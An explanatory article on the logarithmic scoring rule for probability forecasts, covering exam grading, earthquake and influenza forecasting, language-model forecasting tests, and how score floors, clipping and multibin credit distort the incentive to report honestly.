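# Criticisms and practical problems of the logarithmic scoring rule

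## How the logarithmic score works, shown on a graded exam

The logarithmic scoring rule is a way of grading probability forecasts. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Higher scores are better. The maximum is 0, the logarithm of 1, and every other score is negative. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 80% scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, if it rains, and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it stays dry. The statistician I. J. Good described the rule in 1952.

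In theory, the rule rewards honest forecasts. Its critics object that a single forecast of zero probability can bring an infinite penalty if the outcome occurs, and that scores depend too much on very small probabilities. They add that results change with the choice of outcome categories, and that honest forecasting is no longer the best strategy when only the top score wins.

The whole mechanism is visible in a graded exam. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes a midterm for graduate students of decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. It has 15 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, and students write a probability next to every answer instead of ticking one. If r is the probability a student gave to the right answer, the question earns

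points = a + b ln r, with a = 100/15 ≈ 6.67 and b = a/ln 4 ≈ 4.81.

The two constants only set the scale. A perfect exam scores 100 points and an exam with 0.25 on each answer scores 0, so a negative mark means the student did worse than someone with no idea.

| Probability on the right answer | Points for the question | Exam total if the other 14 answers are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 100 |
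| 0.25 | 0 | 93.3 |
| 0.01 | −15.5 | 77.9 |
| 0.001 | −26.6 | 66.8 |
| 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

Every tenfold cut in r costs another 11 points or so, which is more than a question can earn.

### Why an honest report pays

An ordinary multiple-choice exam records only which answer a student thinks is most likely. On a two-answer question, a student who is 85% sure of an answer gets the same mark as one who is 51% sure of it. A student who is 49% sure of it picks the other answer and gets the opposite mark, despite knowing almost the same as the student who is 51% sure.

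Asking for probabilities does not solve this problem by itself. Shuford and Brown (1974) worked through the obvious scheme in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Under this scheme, students earn points in proportion to the probability they put on the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a student is 70% sure of A. Writing 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while claiming certainty in A earns 0.7. The student should therefore claim certainty, so the teacher learns only which answer the student thinks is more likely.

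Under the logarithmic rule, the same student's expected score for writing r on answer A is 0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r). This is −0.611 at r = 0.7. It is lower if the student writes a less confident number (−0.693 at r = 0.5) or a more confident one (−0.765 at 0.9, −1.389 at 0.99). In general, for a belief p, the slope of the expected score is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). The slope is zero only at r = p, and the curve bends downward everywhere, so r = p is the only maximum. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that an honest report has a higher expected score than any other. A rule is merely proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but others may tie with it.

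The cost of misreporting has an exact form. If p_i is the student's real probability for answer i and r_i the one on paper, the expected loss is the sum over all answers of

p_i ln(p_i / r_i).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of believed to reported probability, weighted by the beliefs. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. A student who believes 0.7 but writes 0.9 lowers their expected score by 0.154, the gap between the two expected scores above; on the exam, the loss is b times that. As the reported probability of an answer the student thinks possible approaches zero, the ratio and the expected loss grow without limit.

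When a student reports their beliefs honestly, their expected score is the sum of p_i ln p_i, which rises only as those beliefs grow sharper. Bickel points out that an honest student whose confidence matches their accuracy can therefore do better only by learning more of the material.

All this assumes that students want the highest expected number of points. A student who fears a bad mark more than they value a good one has a reason to hedge by reporting probabilities closer to an even spread. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, calculated how much such a student should hedge under a standard model of risk aversion. In many situations the best hedge was smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the other two, which is surprising given the infinite penalty. If the midterm counts for no more than about a quarter of the grade,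 even quite fearful students should shift their probabilities by no more than 0.03. Competition for a limited number of A's has the opposite effect, giving students a reason to report more extreme probabilities.

The students' reports look fairly honest. Over five years, 1,030 students reported 61,800 probabilities, and answers given a particular probability were mostly correct about that often. However, *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) notes that reports above 0.9 were overconfident. Even with good calibration, both hedging and competition may have distorted the reports, since their effects could partly cancel.

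The main alternative to the logarithmic score is the Brier score, also called the quadratic score, which dates from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on verifying weather forecasts. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability reported for each answer and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, and a perfect report scores 0. The Brier score is also strictly proper, but it limits the penalty for a confident mistake. A student who was certain of a wrong answer scores 2, the worst possible score.

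That limit appealed to instructors at the US Military Academy at West Point. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules in an Absolute Grading Environment*, Dees, Gilliam and Kwinn describe a version reversed and rescaled so that higher is better and each question earns between 0 and 5 points. A cadet who spread probability evenly over four answers earned 3.125 points. One who was certain and wrong lost only that question's five points and could continue the course. Of 67 cadets who answered a survey before seeing their marks, 59 liked the scheme at least as well as ordinary multiple choice.

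### A zero on the right answer

Bickel applied the score of minus infinity literally when grading courses. A student who assigned zero probability to an answer that turned out to be right, on the midterm or any weekly quiz, had to drop the class or take an F. The midterm usually counted for 20% of the grade and the quizzes for 10%. There were twelve one-question quizzes in a semester, so a student could have to drop or fail the course over a question worth less than 1% of the grade. Bickel explained this in the first lecture, and students who stayed were accepting the rule. Some students left at that point, but Bickel never learned why.

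Students could protect themselves with an optional "safe harbor" statement, in which they named a small value, say 0.001. The grader replaced every exact zero with that value and rescaled the other probabilities. A report of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0) became roughly (0.2997, 0.2997, 0.3996, 0.001), so if the fourth answer was right, the student got about −26.6 points and stayed in the class. The statement covered only exact zeros. If the same student had written 0.0001, the grader would have left it unchanged and the score would have been about −37.6, worse than for writing 0. Bickel compares the arrangement to a climber's rope, which prevents death but not injury.

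Bickel does not report how many students chose the rope or what values they named. The lowest midterm score in the five years was −50, so nobody in the data scored minus infinity. Safe harbors or students' caution may explain this, or the data may leave out students who dropped the class.

The complaint against this regime is that one slip can outweigh everything else a student did. Dees and colleagues object that a student could in theory fail an entire course over its smallest question. In the table above, a student who gives fourteen perfect answers and puts 0.001 on the right answer to the remaining question gets about 67 points. If the student puts 0 on it instead, the total falls to minus infinity. A student who put 0 on all fifteen right answers would get the same total, so the exam no longer measures how much either student knows.

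In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill, early advocates of probability testing, proved the rule's most distinctive property and then asked, "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" (quoted by the mathematician Randall McCutcheon). Eight years later, Shuford and Brown concluded that nobody could strictly apply the rule in practice, and they allowed no reported probability below 0.01.

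Bickel replies that students choose the probabilities they report, so a student who is afraid of scoring minus infinity can avoid writing a zero. Some students raise a good objection: if the rule rewards honesty and they truly believe an answer is impossible, then zero is the honest report. Bickel questions that belief by asking whether they have ever been sure of something and then found out they were wrong, or swapped two answers on an answer sheet. The wrong options on an exam are also seldom random, since instructors draw them from common and tempting mistakes.

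These questions are based on Cromwell's rule, a maxim of Bayesian statistics that nothing possible should be given probability zero. Bayesian updating multiplies a starting probability by a factor that reflects the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

The arithmetic supports Bickel when a student reports certainty on purpose. A student who feels certain and still leaves 0.001 on each of the other three answers gives up about 0.014 points, or a fifth of a point over the whole exam. It is hard to justify risking an F to avoid so small a loss, especially in a course on decision making. (Bickel concedes in the 2009 paper that the scheme may not suit a course on pre-Renaissance European history.) But this defence doesn't cover students who report a zero by accident. Suppose a student leaves the first answer blank and writes 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for the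 others. Those add up to 1.1, and the course's rules for tidying up such reports turn the blank into a zero. If the first answer is correct and there is no safe harbor, this mistake in addition earns the same F as misplaced certainty.

McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, finds the lack of forgiveness reasonable, because someone who gave zero probability to something true would accept, and lose, any number of bets against it. McCutcheon also thinks the rule is mild for probabilities above zero. Even a forecaster who gave the actual outcome one chance in a trillion loses only about 40 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms). On Bickel's exam, though, giving the correct answer that probability would score about −126 points on a single question, more than enough to wipe out a perfect score on all the rest.

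### Why only the right answer counts

The Brier score is also strictly proper, and it is bounded, so strict propriety alone is not a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. Its advocates also cite locality, which means that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The student's score is the same however they spread the remaining probability over the wrong answers.

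Shuford and colleagues proved that with more than two possible answers, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the right answer, apart from changes of scale. Suppose the score is a smooth function f of that probability. For honesty to be optimal, a student who reports honestly must gain nothing by shifting a little probability from one answer to another, which requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) for any two answers. With three or more answers, p₁ and p₂ can vary separately, so x f′(x) must be the same constant for every x, and f must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon later showed that the theorem holds without the assumption of smoothness. It fails with two answers because the probability of one determines that of the other, so every rule is local.

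Dees and colleagues saw merit in looking for a strictly proper rule that is both local and bounded. By the theorem, no such rule exists for questions with more than two answers, so a teacher who wants to avoid the infinite penalty must give up either locality or strict properness.

Giving up locality has a drawback that students would notice, because one student can beat another despite putting less probability on the right answer. Suppose A is the right answer out of four. One student puts 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B. Another puts 0.45 on A and divides the rest evenly among the other three. Their Brier scores are 0.50 and about 0.40, and lower is better, so the second student wins.

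To find out how often this would happen, Bickel took the 1,030 Stanford students' reports, made under the logarithmic rule, and rescored them with the quadratic one. The widest such reversal on each question involved 5.6% of the students on average, and 28.4% on one question. Reversals occurred on all 15 questions in all five years. Over a whole exam they mostly cancel out. The rank correlation between the two sets of total scores was 0.991, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the finding is better evidence of disputes over single questions than of wrong final grades.

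Whether a reversal is unfair depends on whether the way a forecaster spreads probability over the wrong answers should count. McCutcheon argues that it should not, using an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both may be biased. The possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Beatrice gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of a six and Beatrice thinks one in two. If the coin lands heads, Beatrice gets the better Brier score, 0.135 against 0.14, only because of her opinion about the die, which was never rolled. They tie under the logarithmic rule, which counts only the 0.7 that each gave to heads.

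One can accept this and still doubt that it settles the matter for exams. The wrong answers to a question all concern the same subject, and a student who put 0.5 on one of them may hold a definite misconception, while another student was merely unsure. But the Brier score detects this only crudely, because it treats 0.5 on the result of a small calculation error the same as 0.5 on an answer that only a student who had misunderstood the whole topic would choose.

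## Small probabilities and score floors in the testing of AI forecasters

Forecasters of wars, earthquakes or bank failures often have reason to report probabilities below 0.001, and the logarithmic score can then cause trouble even when nobody reports a zero. The economist Reinhard Selten made the standard complaint in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), which prefers the Brier score. Selten called the logarithmic rule hypersensitive because the difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ can decide a comparison of two forecasters, although theory is seldom good enough to tell such numbers apart. Selten also thought the rule insensitive, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that could happen has an infinite expected loss, however accurate the rest of the forecast is. The expected loss is therefore the same whether the outcome wrongly ruled out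 had a one-in-a-million chance or an even chance.

One very small probability can offset a small advantage on every other question in a test. Suppose that two forecasters answer 1,000 questions and that one of the outcomes is a great surprise. The cautious forecaster gave it a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the bold one gave it 10⁻¹⁰, though neither could estimate such a small number well. They score −11.5 and −23.0 on that question, so the bold forecaster falls behind by ln 100,000, or 11.5 points. To catch up, the bold forecaster must gain 0.0115 points on each of the other 999 questions, which means giving every actual outcome about 1.2% more probability than the cautious one did (50.6% instead of 50%, for example).

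Such a surprise should almost never happen, though. If the right probability is 10⁻⁵, a forecaster who writes 10⁻¹⁰ loses only about 0.0001 points on average. Hypersensitivity therefore mainly adds luck to finite comparisons and hardly affects a forecaster's expected score.

The computer scientist Eric Neyman points out that the logarithmic rule suits users who need to distinguish between very small probabilities. An engineer deciding whether a dam needs a second spillway cares a great deal whether the yearly chance of failure is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰. The Brier scores of those two forecasts differ by only 0.00004 even if the dam fails. This is a good answer to Selten when forecasters have some real basis for their small numbers, but not when they are guessing.

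### Rare earthquakes under the two scores

Small probabilities matter in earthquake forecasting, and forecasters have models that produce them. A typical forecast divides a region into cells and gives each cell a probability of at least one earthquake. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, compared the Brier and logarithmic scores for a cell with a true probability of 0.001. They chose 0.001 because it was close to an estimate for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before a destructive earthquake there.

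The expected Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. If an earthquake has a probability of 0.001, a seismologist who calls it impossible therefore has a better expected score than one who gives it a probability of 0.003, or any other probability above 0.002. The expected logarithmic score depends on the ratio of the forecast to the true probability, and is minus infinity for a forecast of 0. The two rules also disagree over a whole map of Italy. A map that shows every cell at a thousandth of its true probability beats one that shows every cell at four times its true probability under the Brier score, but loses to it under the logarithmic score.

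Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice when forecasts trigger public alarms, because overconfidence could then lead to deaths. They think the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when two yes-or-no forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the more uncertain one has the better expected logarithmic score, while their expected Brier scores are equal. The logarithmic scores tie only when the true probability is exactly one half. If the true probability is 0.01, forecasts of 0.001 and 0.019 are equally far off, but the lower one adds 0.014 to the expected logarithmic loss and the higher one adds 0.003.

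This preference can make a score seem better at identifying the more accurate forecast. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often each score would identify the better of two forecasts over 10,000 cells, allowing for chance. One forecast gave every cell a probability of 0.001 and the other gave a third of that. When the true probability was 0.001, the logarithmic score identified the better forecast 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. The remaining results were nearly all inconclusive.

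But the gap arises because the logarithmic score ranks the higher forecast first once 12 cells have had earthquakes, and the Brier score does so at 13. The two forecasts break even at about 6.1 active cells under the logarithmic score and 6.7 under the Brier score, so the logarithmic score slightly favours the higher forecast. When the lower forecast was true, each score picked it about 15% of the time, and with 20,000 cells the logarithmic score was less likely to give a conclusive result. It is better at detecting forecasts that are too low, but worse when the low forecast is correct.

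### Wrong records in tests of language models

Researchers now test AI language models on large sets of questions about future events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They think every common measure has problems.

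They object that the Brier score gives too little weight to skill on rare events. For a yes-or-no question, they use the squared distance between the reported probability of "yes" and the outcome (1 or 0), which is half the sum used for the exam; lower is again better. Suppose half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but has no insight into the coin tosses, averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1, which is clearly better.

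The logarithmic score would make this almost a tie. If the second forecaster gets to 0.15 by giving one side of each coin toss about 82% and being right that often, the average losses are 0.347 for the expert on rare events and 0.338 for the expert on coin tosses. This is an advantage for a tester who cares about rare events, but it depends on correct records of what happened.

Records of outcomes contain errors. Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways. In earlier work by Paleka and other colleagues, an automated system that looked up answers online got 1% to 5% of them wrong.

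If an event never happens, but the record has a 1% chance of wrongly showing that it did, a forecaster who reports a probability of 0.0001 loses 9.21 points when the record is wrong and almost nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of about 0.092. A forecaster who reports 0.01 has an expected loss of only about 0.056. The worse forecast therefore gets the better expected score, although with perfect records the losses would have been 0.0001 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second. The worse forecast also does better under the Brier score, but only slightly, with an expected loss of 0.0099 compared with 0.0100.

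Paleka and colleagues show that the problem does not require a test full of near-certain questions. In their toy model, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every recorded answer has the same chance η of being wrong. A forecaster who reports each true probability has an expected loss of ½ + η. A more cautious forecaster "clamps" the reports, raising any below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. The best choice is t = 2η/(1 + 2η), which reduces the expected loss by

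2η − ln(1 + 2η).

This is positive for every error rate, so clamping beats reporting the true probability. The gain is tiny when errors are rare. If 1% of records are wrong, the best t is about 0.02 and clamping saves 0.0002 points per question, out of a loss of 0.51. Few questions in this model have extreme probabilities, but on the near-certain question above, moving from 0.0001 to 0.01 saved 0.036 points, 180 times as much. The harm in a real test therefore depends heavily on how many such questions it contains.

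The logarithmic rule is still strictly proper for forecasts of the recorded answer. If an event has probability p and the record is wrong with probability η, the recorded answer is "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. A forecaster who reports this number does better than one who clamps, and with 1% errors the gain in the toy model is about twice as large. But the tester wanted a forecast of the event, and is now rewarding forecasts that also account for recording errors.

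### A floor under the score

The obvious fix is to set a floor that limits how much a forecaster can lose on one question. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability below some small number ε, the tester treats that probability as ε, so no score can fall below ln ε. The US influenza forecasting contest, for instance, used a floor of −10.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model to search for news and forecast an event on several dates before its outcome is known. Training rewards the model according to its score. The researchers used the Brier score for their main results but also tried the logarithmic score with ε = 0.001, which limited rewards to between −6.91 and 0.

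They also prove that this floor breaks properness. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability δ, where δ is less than ε. If the event happens, the score is ln ε whether the forecaster reported δ or 0. If it doesn't happen, reporting δ scores ln(1 − δ), which is slightly negative, while reporting 0 scores the maximum of 0. The forecaster therefore gains −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) on average by reporting 0 instead of δ. This gain is small, about 0.0005 points for δ = 0.0005, but it means that honest reporting no longer maximizes the expected score.

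The incentive extends to events somewhat more likely than ε. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q, and q is above ε. Among reports of at least ε, the honest one is still the best, since the floor does not affect them. Among reports below ε, the best is 0. The forecaster only has to compare q with 0. Reporting 0 costs q ln(q/ε) on average, because the score is lower if the event happens. It gains −(1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small. Reporting 0 therefore wins when

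ln(q/ε) < 1, or q < e × ε (approximately),

where e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.001, a forecaster does best to call any event with a probability below about 0.0027 impossible. This is the opposite of what a tester would want from a rule chosen for its treatment of rare events.

The distortion can be much larger when a question has many possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives one outcome 80% and divides the other 20% equally among a hundred unlikely ones, so that each gets 0.2%. With the same floor, reporting these probabilities honestly has an expected score of −1.42. Reporting 100% for the favourite has an expected score of −1.38, so the floor rewards the forecaster for overstating their confidence.

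It is less clear whether a language model would learn to exploit this. In a side experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on the floored logarithmic score averaged −1.54 on that score, while one trained on the Brier score averaged −1.52. A gap this small between two trained models is weak evidence that the floor did any harm. Dividing the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, a routine step in the training method, had a much larger effect, lowering the average score by about half a point whichever reward the model was trained on.

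### Clipping the forecast

A score floor encourages forecasters to call unlikely events impossible, because a report of 0 still gets the perfect score of 0 if the event doesn't happen. Clipping avoids this problem on yes-or-no questions. The tester moves every report into the range from ε to 1 − ε and then applies the ordinary logarithmic score. With ε = 0.001, a report of 0 counts as 0.001, so it scores ln 0.999 instead of 0 if the event doesn't happen.

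Under the clipped rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0005 gets the same score for any report from 0 to 0.001 and a lower expected score for any higher report. The honest report ties with others for best, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For beliefs inside the range, the honest report is still the single best one. Bickel's safe harbor, by contrast, changed only reports of exactly zero.

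With three or more outcomes, clipping can reward a dishonest report, because the clipped numbers may add up to more than 1. If a forecaster's beliefs are 0.997, 0.0015 and 0.0015, and ε = 0.001, an honest report has an expected score of −0.0225. A report of 1, 0 and 0 becomes 0.999, 0.001 and 0.001 after clipping, and has an expected score of −0.0217, which is better. The tester can rescale the clipped numbers to add up to 1, but even then honest reporting is only approximately optimal.

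Clipping also discards the information that Neyman's user wanted. With ε = 0.001, forecasts of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ always get the same score. Clipping removes the hypersensitivity that Selten criticized because it ignores all differences between probabilities below ε.

### How the choice of ε sets the price of an error

On yes-or-no questions, clipping is proper for any ε below one half, so testers need another basis for choosing ε. The choice greatly affects the results, since the penalty for a confident error is 6.9 points at ε = 0.001 and 13.8 points at ε = 10⁻⁶.

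Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, used the smaller value. They studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, and scored the probability of eventual success that the agent stated at each step. In 201 runs of customer-service tasks, most of the stated probabilities were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but the agent often failed. Its average score was 5.66 points below that of a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. A standard statistical correction of the probabilities raised the score to 0.008 points above that of the constant forecast, but changed a common measure of how well the probabilities rank successes above failures by only 0.01. This shows a strength of the logarithmic score, which revealed severe overconfidence that the ranking measure did not.

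However, the size of the gap depends partly on where the testers clipped the probabilities. A forecast of 0.95 loses only 3.0 points when the task fails, so most of a 5.66-point gap must come from forecasts of near certainty. A forecast of 1.00 on a failed task loses 13.8 points because Raghu and colleagues clipped at 10⁻⁶, and clipping at 0.001 would have halved that penalty.

The choice of clipping threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and favour the right side on 95 of them. One always claims certainty and the other always says 70%. With clipping at 0.001, the certain forecaster loses 34.6 points and the hesitant one loses 39.9. If the same forecasts are clipped at 10⁻⁶ instead, the certain forecaster loses 69.1 points and ranks second.

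A tester can base the choice partly on recording errors. The table gives the penalty for a confident error at four values of ε. It also gives the probability below which a forecaster should report 0 if the tester uses a floor, and the expected loss from a correct claim of certainty if the tester clips and 1% of the records are wrong.

| ε | Score for a confident error | With a floor: report 0 below this probability | With clipping: expected loss when certain and right, 1% of records wrong |
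|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.127 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.0027 | 0.070 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | 0.0000027 | 0.138 |

The last column is lowest when ε equals the error rate. A smaller ε increases the penalty when an outcome is recorded wrongly, while a larger one lowers the scores of forecasters who were right to be sure by too much. Shuford and Brown's limit of 0.01 for exams would therefore suit a test in which 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, at least for near-certain questions.

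Forecasters can also protect themselves by clamping their probabilities. BLF, a rival system that Ye and colleagues tested, kept its yes-or-no forecasts between 0.05 and 0.95. In the toy model of Paleka and colleagues, this clamp would be optimal if about 2.6% of the records were wrong, which is within the range they report for automated checking. A tester who wants to tell 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻¹⁰ would need fewer than one error in 100,000 records.

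## Dividing outcomes into categories in US influenza forecasting

A forecaster may give the actual outcome a small probability because they did not expect it, or only because the organisers divided the possible outcomes into many narrow categories. The effect of narrow categories is easy to see in FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run in almost every season since 2013–14.

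Research teams submit new forecasts every week. Until 2020, they forecast the percentage of doctor visits in which the patient had a flu-like illness, weighted by state population. The seven targets were the percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead, its highest value in the season (the peak intensity), the week of that peak, and the onset week, when the percentage first reaches a regional baseline and stays at or above it for at least two more weeks.

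For each target, a team divided its probability among bins. The peak week had 33 bins, one for each week the peak could fall in. For targets that were percentages, CDC used bins one percentage point wide in 2014–15 and half a point wide in 2015–16. In later seasons the bins were a tenth of a point wide, which made 131 bins.

CDC averaged a team's logarithmic scores and exponentiated the average to get a probability, which it calls forecast skill. Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, interpret forecast skill as the geometric average of the probabilities that a model assigned to what happened. For example, the geometric average of 0.5 and 0.02 is 0.1. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1.

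Scores had a floor of −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.000045. The floor made the rule improper, as the previous section explains, but its effect was more visible for teams that missed a week, because CDC scored every missing forecast as −10. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) lists one model that missed the first five weeks of a 19-week evaluation period. Those five scores would have limited its skill to 0.07 even if every later forecast had been perfect. Its skill for one-week-ahead forecasts was 0.061, which implies an average of about 0.8 in the weeks it submitted a forecast. The median for all teams was 0.66.

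### More bins, lower scores

A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over k bins always scores −ln k, which is −3.50 (a skill of 0.030) for the 33 peak-week bins and −4.88 (a skill of 0.008) for the 131 percentage bins. These scores differ even though the two forecasts are equally uninformative, so there is little to learn from comparing a peak-week score with a percentage score, and McGowan and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

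Comparisons between seasons have the same problem if the bins change. To compare 2015–16 with the season before, McGowan and colleagues rescored the 2015–16 forecasts under the older rules, and the median skill for one-week-ahead forecasts fell from 0.66 to 0.34. The older bins were wider, but the newer rules also gave credit for the bins on either side of the correct one, so they accepted a range of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1 under the older rules. Median skill had therefore risen from 0.14 the previous season to 0.34 under the same rules, but a reader who compared the published scores would have thought it had risen to 0.66.

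Splitting a bin adds ln p to the score, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct part of the bin, given that the outcome fell somewhere in it. Suppose a forecaster gives week 9 a probability of 0.1 and week 10 a probability of 0.3, and the peak comes in week 10. If the two weeks share a bin, the score is ln 0.4, or −0.92. If each week has its own bin, the score is ln 0.3, or −1.20. Here p is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so the split adds ln 0.75, or −0.29.

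Defenders of the logarithmic rule count this as a merit, because the total score is the same whether the forecaster answers one detailed question or a broad question followed by a narrower one. Among continuous functions, only multiples of the logarithm turn products into sums. A participant in an online discussion, *It is a deductive fact that no other scoring rule*, notes that some wildly discontinuous functions also do this, but they do not give proper rules.

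Because of this property, if two teams forecasting the same target divide a bin's probability in the same proportions, splitting the bin also lowers both scores by the same amount and doesn't change the gap between them.

Exponentiation turns that gap into a ratio, however, so subtracting one skill from another can mislead. Reich and colleagues found that, compared with a forecast based on historical averages, the better models raised skill from 0.37 to 0.54 in New England and from 0.12 to 0.24 in the region that includes Texas. They describe New England's improvement of 0.17 as the largest of any region. But skill doubled in the Texas region, a gain of about 0.69 in the logarithmic score, while New England gained only about 0.38.

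### Near misses and the ranked probability score

The logarithmic score ignores the order of weeks and percentages. Suppose the peak comes in week 10 and two forecasters each gave that week a probability of 0.2. The first divided the remaining 0.8 equally between weeks 9 and 11, while the second put it all on the last week of December, ten weeks too early. Both score −1.61, though a hospital would much rather have had the first forecast.

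The ranked probability score does take order into account. For each week of the season, the scorer takes the forecast probability that the peak will have come by then, subtracts 1 if it has come or 0 if it hasn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. The forecaster who favoured the weeks on either side of the peak scores 0.32, and the one who favoured December scores 6.4.

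The ranked probability score is proper but not local, since it depends on how a forecaster spread probability over the outcomes that did not occur. It also penalizes false certainty much less than the logarithmic score does. If the peak comes in week 10, a forecaster who was certain of week 9 scores 1, while one who spread probability evenly over all 33 weeks scores 3.8, where lower is better. The logarithmic score ranks the two the other way round, because the certain forecaster gave the actual week a probability of zero. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) consider it an advantage that the ranked probability score needs no arbitrary floor, but accept that it may seem too lenient in some settings.

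### Credit for neighbouring bins

From 2015–16, CDC added up the probabilities of the correct bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. For the onset and the peak, this "multibin" score included one week on either side. For the percentages, it included one bin on either side when bins were half a point wide, and later five on either side when bins were a tenth of a point wide. In an example from CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team gives weeks 44, 45 and 46 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores ln 0.6, or −0.51.

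One reason for the change was that doctors' reports keep arriving after CDC first publishes a week's figure. A later revision could move the outcome into the next bin and sharply lower the score of a good forecast. The change also suited health officials, for whom an error of one week seldom matters. As a side effect, it put the targets on a more similar scale. A forecast that spread its probability evenly across the bins now had a skill of 3/33, or 0.09, for the peak week and 11/131, or 0.08, for the percentages.

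But the multibin score is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak will come in week 9, 10 or 11, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An honest report scores ln 0.7 if the peak comes in week 9 or 11, and 0 if it comes in week 10, so its expected score is 0.6 × ln 0.7, or about −0.21. If the forecaster instead claims to be certain of week 10, the score is 0, the maximum, in all three cases.

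Bracher (2019) explains in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* why the multibin score rewards forecasters for submitting sharper forecasts than they believe. The score equals the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. Blurring replaces each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its credited neighbours. Since the ordinary score is proper, a forecaster does best if the blurred forecast matches their beliefs, which requires submitting a sharper one.

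The report with the highest expected score can be very different from what the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak has a probability of 1/3 of falling in week 4 and 1/6 of falling in each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. The best report puts 0.5 on week 3, 0.5 on week 5 and nothing on week 4. Its expected score is −0.46, compared with −0.64 for reporting the true beliefs. Anyone who took this report as the forecaster's sincere opinion would conclude that the peak could not fall in week 4, which the forecaster considers the most likely week.

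To test whether this mattered in practice, Bracher used the national forecasts that a successful team at Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016–17. Bracher treated each forecast as the team's honest belief, calculated which report would have the best expected multibin score given that belief, and then scored both against what happened. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Target | Average score as submitted | Average score after reshaping |
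|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak intensity | −0.62 | −0.59 |

Reshaping improved all seven scores without adding any information about influenza. For the one-week-ahead forecasts, it raised skill from 0.74 to 0.83. The reshaped forecasts consisted of separate spikes, which Bracher thought would be of little use to health officials. These results come from one team in one season, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would usually be. But if a forecaster's beliefs are well calibrated, the best report is mathematically guaranteed to score at least as well on average as an honest one.

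Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. The greater worry was that teams often tune their models to the organisers' chosen score and could distort their forecasts without noticing.

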